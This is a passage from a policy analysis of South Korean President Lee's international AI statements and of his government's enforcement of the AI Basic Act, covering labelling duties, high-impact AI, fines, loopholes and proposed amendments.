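The Initiative does not bind the participating economies, which may implement it flexibly and face no penalty for doing nothing. They "encourage" voluntary reviews of each economy's readiness for AI and may exchange policies and training methods. Officials will review progress every year until a final review in 2030.

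The APEC leaders promised to keep improving the security, trustworthiness and reliability of AI, but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in their text. It has no provisions for testing dangerous models, reporting accidents or keeping people in control. The Seoul Declaration, adopted at a summit South Korea hosted 18 months earlier, listed safety first among its three principles. Leaving safety out probably made agreement easier, because APEC works by consensus and its members include both the United States and China. The American government could accept a text that acknowledges members' "different approaches" to AI policy and creates no authority over them.

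Lee got his idea of an AI basic society into the Initiative, though not under that name. One of the Initiative's aims is "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", which is almost word for word how he had described the idea to the Security Council. The most concrete commitment is South Korea's plan to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and the exchange of information, which it will fund and run alone.

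Since then there have mostly been meetings and statements. APEC's digital and AI ministers referred to carrying out the Initiative in their July 2026 statement (APEC, 2026). They also agreed to promote affordable AI tools in local languages for small businesses, and to cooperate against online fraud and data breaches. These commitments are voluntary too, and the ministers will discuss implementation again in Vietnam in 2027, according to CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*. On 24 July a forum in Chengdu, China, called for secure development and responsible adoption of AI, and in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) members again promised to implement the Initiative.

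South Korea was still establishing the AI Center, the Initiative's one new institution, when the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *Lee urges APEC leaders to back renewed talks with North Korea* (Yi, 2026). Lee told business leaders there that what mattered now was putting the Initiative into practice, iNews24 reported. He was right, because the center had not opened after a year.

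### The G7 summit and the San Francisco Declaration

Lee attended the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, as a guest in June 2026. At a session on international partnerships on 16 June, he said that many developing countries lacked enough access to AI's opportunities. He argued that donors should help them so that a technology gap does not become a growth gap. He again presented the Global AI Basic Society as his vision, according to iNews24. France then issued documents on international partnership, cancer and Ebola, none of them specifically about AI. South Korea supported all three, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* (2026).

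A separate working lunch the next day covered AI. Its title listed safety first, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, spoke about addressing AI's risks and building a trustworthy framework. Lee called for inclusive growth and cybersecurity, according to New Kerala's *Importance of intl cooperation to strengthen resilience of energy supply chains* (2026). He had named cyberattacks among the dangers he described at the Security Council, so he was still raising one of his earlier security concerns.

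On 24 July he presented the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at a summit of technology companies. Despite its name, it is a speech by one president, and no other government signed it. Lee made four commitments on South Korea's behalf:

1. It will become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, with a reliable supply of memory chips and a hub of data centres and physical AI.
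2. It will use AI faster than any other country, in factories, public services and daily life, and let companies test their products there. Lee cited AI for All as part of this.
3. It will help other countries develop AI suited to their languages, cultures and industries, partly through a Global AI Hub with international organisations.
4. It will make AI more responsible and human-centred and spread the benefits to everyone.

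The first two commitments are mainly an offer to investors, with the June investment plans as evidence. The third is both aid and business, since Lee described help for developing countries as an investment in a larger AI market. Safety comes under the fourth, where Lee said South Korea wanted to share its experience of putting "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into practice and cited the AI Basic Act. He promised no particular safety test or limit on AI. He admitted that "no country has a complete answer yet" on sharing the gains and offered to experiment with others.

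In this speech, Lee warned of chip shortages and of benefits that reach only a privileged few. He did not mention loss of control, AI-enabled terrorism, an arms race or any threat to humanity's survival. In his closing remarks, he called AI a "new fire" that humanity had discovered. He used the comparison to say that AI was unavoidable and that South Korea was good at responding to such situations, according to iNews24.

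### Did his emphasis change?

| Occasion | Audience | Subject | Dangers Lee named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, September 2025 | Governments | Peace and security | Loss of control, arms race, terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, inequality, humanity's downfall |
| APEC, November 2025 | Heads of government | Economic cooperation | Gaps between economies |
| G7, June 2026 | Heads of government | Development and AI adoption | Gaps between countries, cyber threats |
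| San Francisco, July 2026 | Technology companies | AI investment | Chip shortages, benefits confined to a few |
| APEC business summit, November 2026 | Business leaders | Trade and investment | Economic fragmentation |

Audience alone doesn't explain the difference between what Lee said in New York and in San Francisco. He was speaking to diplomats in New York and investors in San Francisco, and a president who wants companies to build data centres in his country has little reason to tell them that their product might destroy humanity. But the leaders at Gyeongju also represented governments, and Lee had stopped talking about severe dangers by then, only five weeks after the Council debate.

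The San Francisco audience would also have been less likely than most investors to take offence if Lee had raised the risk of extinction from AI. It included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing that risk should be a global priority.

The subject of each meeting explains more. The Security Council deals with war and terrorism, while APEC deals with trade, and Lee named the dangers that suited the occasion. He probably meant the warnings he gave at the Council, since his own government had chosen AI as the subject of that debate, but he doesn't seem to include them when he talks about AI at meetings on other subjects.

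His statements in the autumn of 2026 fit this reading. In a written address to a Seoul technology forum on 22 October, he described AI as an all-out global contest between states and called for an effective strategy to win it. In the full text, which iNews24 printed, he mentioned neither superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) nor any harm that AI had caused. In Shenzhen in November, he warned that AI could deepen economic fragmentation if only the leading countries and companies cooperated on it.

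Unequal access to AI is the danger Lee has raised most consistently abroad, and the one he offers the most to address, through AI for All and the planned AI Center. He has not made an equally detailed international proposal for keeping AI under human control.

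## How Lee's government applies the AI Basic Act

Lee cited the AI Basic Act in San Francisco as part of South Korea's experience with trustworthy AI, but the National Assembly passed it more than five months before his election, on 26 December 2024, by 260 votes to 1. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* reports that the Act merged 19 bills and had strong support from both main parties, although Yoon had declared martial law only three weeks earlier. Lee's government wrote the enforcement decree, which fills in the details, and decides how strictly to apply the law. The Assembly has also amended the Act since he took office.

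The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the world's first fully implemented general AI law. The European Union passed its law earlier but is phasing it in, and has postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027.

### What the Act requires

The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which are companies that develop and provide AI systems, such as OpenAI, and companies that build products or services on someone else's system. A YouTuber who makes videos with an AI tool is a user and has no duties. A film producer usually has none either, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The Act also covers foreign companies if their AI affects users in Korea. It exempts AI for defence and national security.

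| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and label what it produces |
| Deepfakes (realistic artificial sound, images or video) | Give a notice or label that people can clearly recognise, usually throughout a video. Artistic works have more freedom |
| High-impact AI | Tell users in advance, manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep people in supervision and keep records |
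| High-performance AI | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |

For ordinary AI output, a company can use a label that people can see or hear, or an invisible one that only software can read. If it uses an invisible label, it must also tell the user at least once that AI generated the output. A notice on the screen is enough for a chatbot conversation, but a downloadable file needs its own label.

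AI counts as high-impact only if it is used in a field that the Act lists and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The fields listed in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment and government decisions about the public. They also include judgments about individuals "such as employment and loan assessments". Companies must check for themselves whether their AI qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

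South Korea defines high-performance AI mainly by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). The law firm Cooley (2026) found this figure in the draft decree, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, confirms it for the law in force. The guide also lists two other criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the threshold in operations per second, but it is the total for all of training.

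The threshold is high for Korean developers. If one Nvidia B200 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic, a thousand of them would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to reach it. Ryu described the support for the national model contest as 1,000 GPUs at a time, so the contest's models are probably below the threshold unless the teams add a lot of their own computing. For now, the duties will probably apply mainly to foreign models.

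The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000 at the exchange rate used in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. This is very little for a large company. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country if, for example, its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that amount. The ministry can also order a company to suspend or correct what it is doing, but the penalty for ignoring the order is also a fine.

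The Act also provides a legal basis for South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a state research body that opened in November 2024. The institute studies AI risks and how to test for them. It cannot punish anyone, since the ministry holds the power to investigate companies and issue orders.

### A first year without fines

The ministry presented its plans for the decree on 8 September 2025, when Lee launched the National AI Strategy Committee. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the ministry promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines. The trade association for American technology companies asked for a moratorium of at least six months, and preferably a year, because the decree and about 400 pages of guidelines would not be final until December (CCIA, 2025). *South Korea sticks with draft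 AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement.

The duties have applied since January 2026, but the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone until at least 22 January 2027, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend this grace period depending on international standards and market conditions (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

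By September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries from companies, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to the Electronic Times. The queries show that companies are paying attention, but without routine investigations it is hard to know how many comply. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has praised the approach as a reference for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS benefits from light enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach works.

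The ministry has also been late with its own rules. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March 2026 and another on safety for high-performance AI in July. Neither was final by 29 October, according to the Busan Ilbo, so companies did not know exactly what the strictest parts of the Act would require. In August the government did issue the ethics principles the Act provides for. *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026) sets out shared values for developing and using AI, and lists concerns including overdependence on AI, changes to jobs and disinformation.

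Lee himself has said little in public about the Act beyond citing it abroad. On 16 July 2026, five days before the first major amendment took effect, he discussed AI with the science ministry and other agencies. He asked the broadcasting regulator to respond firmly to false information. Seong reports that he also told the privacy regulator not to protect data so strictly that people could hardly use it, nor to promote its use at the expense of protection. He may want the same balance in the AI Basic Act, but he did not mention the Act in the reported remarks. The promises of minimum regulation come from his ministry.

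### The July 2026 amendment

The Assembly passed this amendment on 30 December 2025, before the original Act took effect. Some parts, including changes to the Strategy Committee, applied from January 2026, and the rest from 21 July 2026. The amendment mostly promotes AI and adds no safety duties for companies.

Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy. Under the draft decree of May 2026, which Shin & Kim described, a product qualifies if the Korean AI promotion association confirms that it uses AI or if the ministry designates it. The association's confirmation does not cover safety, and a supplier that has it may still need to find out separately whether its product is high-impact.

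The amendment also requires the government to consult people who have difficulty using AI when making policy, and lets the state pay some or all of their costs. The draft decree counted disabled people, people aged 65 or over and welfare recipients as vulnerable. It also counted job seekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. Students at universities outside the capital region could get help with costs too. This provides a legal basis for part of what Lee wants from the AI basic society. It would probably cover AI coupons for these groups, but not for everyone.

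In October the Assembly changed the Act again, requiring projects that build AI training data with government money to share it through a public platform called AI Hub, Newspim reported.

### When a bank screens applicants with its own AI

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a possible loophole at a legal seminar on 16 November 2026. Suppose a bank develops its own AI and uses it to decide who gets a loan. The bank could argue as follows:

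1. The Act applies to companies that provide AI, or products and services based on it.
2. The bank provides its customers with loans. The AI stays inside the bank.
3. The bank is therefore not an AI business operator.
4. So it doesn't have to tell applicants that an AI assessed them.

An applicant who doesn't know about the AI has little chance of challenging its decision or asking for redress. Kang, who did not claim that the bank's argument was correct, wanted the government to clarify the Act so that companies cannot use that argument, according to ZDNet Korea.

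The bank has some support in the rules. The notice and labelling duties do not apply to AI that a company uses only for its internal work, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. That exception makes sense for an employee who summarises documents with a chatbot, but much less sense for a loan decision, which affects someone outside the company. Lee Kwang-wook also lists loan screening among the uses that need closer examination.

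The bank's reading also conflicts with the purpose of the high-impact category. The Act explicitly lists loan assessments, which banks make. If banks' own systems were exempt, this part of the list would cover little more than companies that sell screening software. Banks can still make this argument until a court or the ministry rejects it, though either would have good reason to do so.

Even when an employee approves or rejects the loan after seeing an AI score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Kang wants clearer criteria for this too.

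An AI that sets insurance premiums can affect people a great deal, but the Act does not specify whether pricing counts as a judgment about their rights and obligations. It introduces hiring and loans with the words "such as", so other judgments may also count. Kang raised the same doubt about automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring, and asked for a clear list instead of putting all of them in the high-impact category. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

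Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks a binding law or decree should define "significant impact", not a ministry notice. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party would classify AI as high-impact if it strongly influences job assignments, workloads or personnel management (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

### Removable watermarks

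A label is useful only if it is still there when people see the content. If someone generates a picture with a properly labelled AI service, removes the watermark and posts the picture on social media, the AI company has still done its duty. Shin & Kim point out that the Act does not penalise the person who removed the watermark, because that person is only a user. The platform has no labelling duty because it did not provide the AI.

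Park Ji-yeon, also of Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the gap for platforms at the November seminar and called for a separate law, ZDNet Korea reported. A bill to amend the law on online networks would require anyone who publishes advertisements to label them. It would cover one common use of deepfakes but not ordinary posts.

Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party wants to split the labelling duty, with developers adding machine-readable labels and service providers adding visible ones. This seems sensible, because a company that uses another company's model may be unable to put an invisible watermark in the output. A Democratic Party bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Neither proposal would stop users from deleting labels.

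### Harm caused by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, make it harder to determine who is responsible for an accident. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the seminar that an agent can make and act on several decisions in a short time, so investigators may be unable to tell which step went wrong. For example, if an online shop's agent started issuing false refunds after an update, the developer could blame the shop's settings and the shop could blame the update.

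Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also wants rules on which actions need human approval beforehand, since a check afterwards may come too late but approving every step would make the agent pointless. He said the Act does not deal adequately with compensation, so the government must work out how existing liability law and insurance should apply. A June bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party aims to prevent accidents by requiring companies to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance.

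On 25 November, Yoon Hye-sun, another Hanyang law professor, went much further and proposed graded licences for AI developers and identifiers for autonomous AI, similar to number plates on cars (Electronic Times). An identifier could help victims find the company behind an agent, but it would not by itself show who was at fault. Jeong was more cautious about new rules and wanted the government to assess their social and economic effects first.

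### Complaints from industry and civil society

The Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business association, sent the ministry 19 requests in October. Its first was to separate AI for internal work from AI services for customers. This need not widen the loophole for banks, because the federation excluded high-impact AI from the request. It also wants:

- the company that turns a general AI product into a high-impact one to take responsibility for managing its risks;
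- a narrower definition of generative AI, so that systems that merely predict scores or probabilities don't need labels;
- clearer exemptions for AI in drug research;
- final versions of the two overdue safety notices.

The federation's objection to publishing how companies meet their high-impact duties is weaker. It says much of the information is confidential technology, and proposes that developers give it to the businesses that use their AI instead of publishing it. Those businesses do need it, but developers currently only have to make an effort to provide it. Under the proposal, though, the people the AI judges would no longer see even the limited information that companies publish now.

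Start-ups have complained that the labelling rules go too far and could slow innovation. Officials replied that 80 to 90 percent of the law promotes the industry, according to eWeek's *South Korea Passes 'World's First' Law to Label AI-Generated Content*. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the complaint, because a start-up can find one labelling duty too expensive however much support the rest of the law offers.

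Rights groups such as Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, object that the Act bans no uses of AI and gives too few rights to people affected by AI. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act* makes a similar criticism of the decree, arguing that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The loan example supports the rights groups, because the applicant's protection depends on whether the bank counts as a provider of AI. It is harder to judge during the grace period whether the government has neutralised the law, but the fines are too small to deter large companies even after the period ends.

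The ministry began reviewing the Act in March 2026, two months after it took effect. The review's 50 members sit on panels for academics, industry and civil society, and a smaller group has been drafting changes since September. Where the panels disagree strongly, the drafters may write two versions of an article, 이 reported. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter. On 16 November the government promised to revise the Act to support business innovation, a promise that addresses industry's complaints more directly than those of the rights groups.

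### The legislative framework of November 2026

Lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the roughly 29 months up to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. That is about 4.7 times as many per month. The figure includes every bill that mentions AI, so it is not a count of new regulations on companies.

The National AI Strategy Committee responded on 6 November with a framework for AI legislation. Ha Jung-woo, its vice-chair, led the meeting, which about 60 people attended (박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). He said he wanted companies to be able to predict the rules and the public to feel safe. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee adopted four principles:

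1. Ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones.
2. Defence and national security should get separate legislation, because the Act exempts them.
3. Rules for companies should clarify existing duties, not add to them.
4. The government should legislate quickly when AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle.

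The first principle has an exception for industries that need a law quickly to stay competitive, such as AI data centres. The framework guides ministries, and the committee will check whether they follow it, but Assembly members can still introduce any bill.

The third principle would allow the government to close the loan loophole, since it could say that a bank's existing duties cover the bank's own AI. A duty for social media platforms to keep AI labels would be new, so supporters would probably have to justify it under the fourth principle. That principle is reasonable for harms that the government can observe and then correct. It is less suitable for the loss of control that Lee described to the Security Council, because it may be too late to legislate by the time that danger is plainly real.

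The committee also created seven task forces. The one on superintelligence reports directly to Ha and must propose ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. The current plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and has 12 strategic areas, including computing, talent, defence and the AI basic society. None is named for safety, though projects within them may deal with it. The committee has not said whether the ten additions will concern control of superintelligent AI, its economic uses or both.
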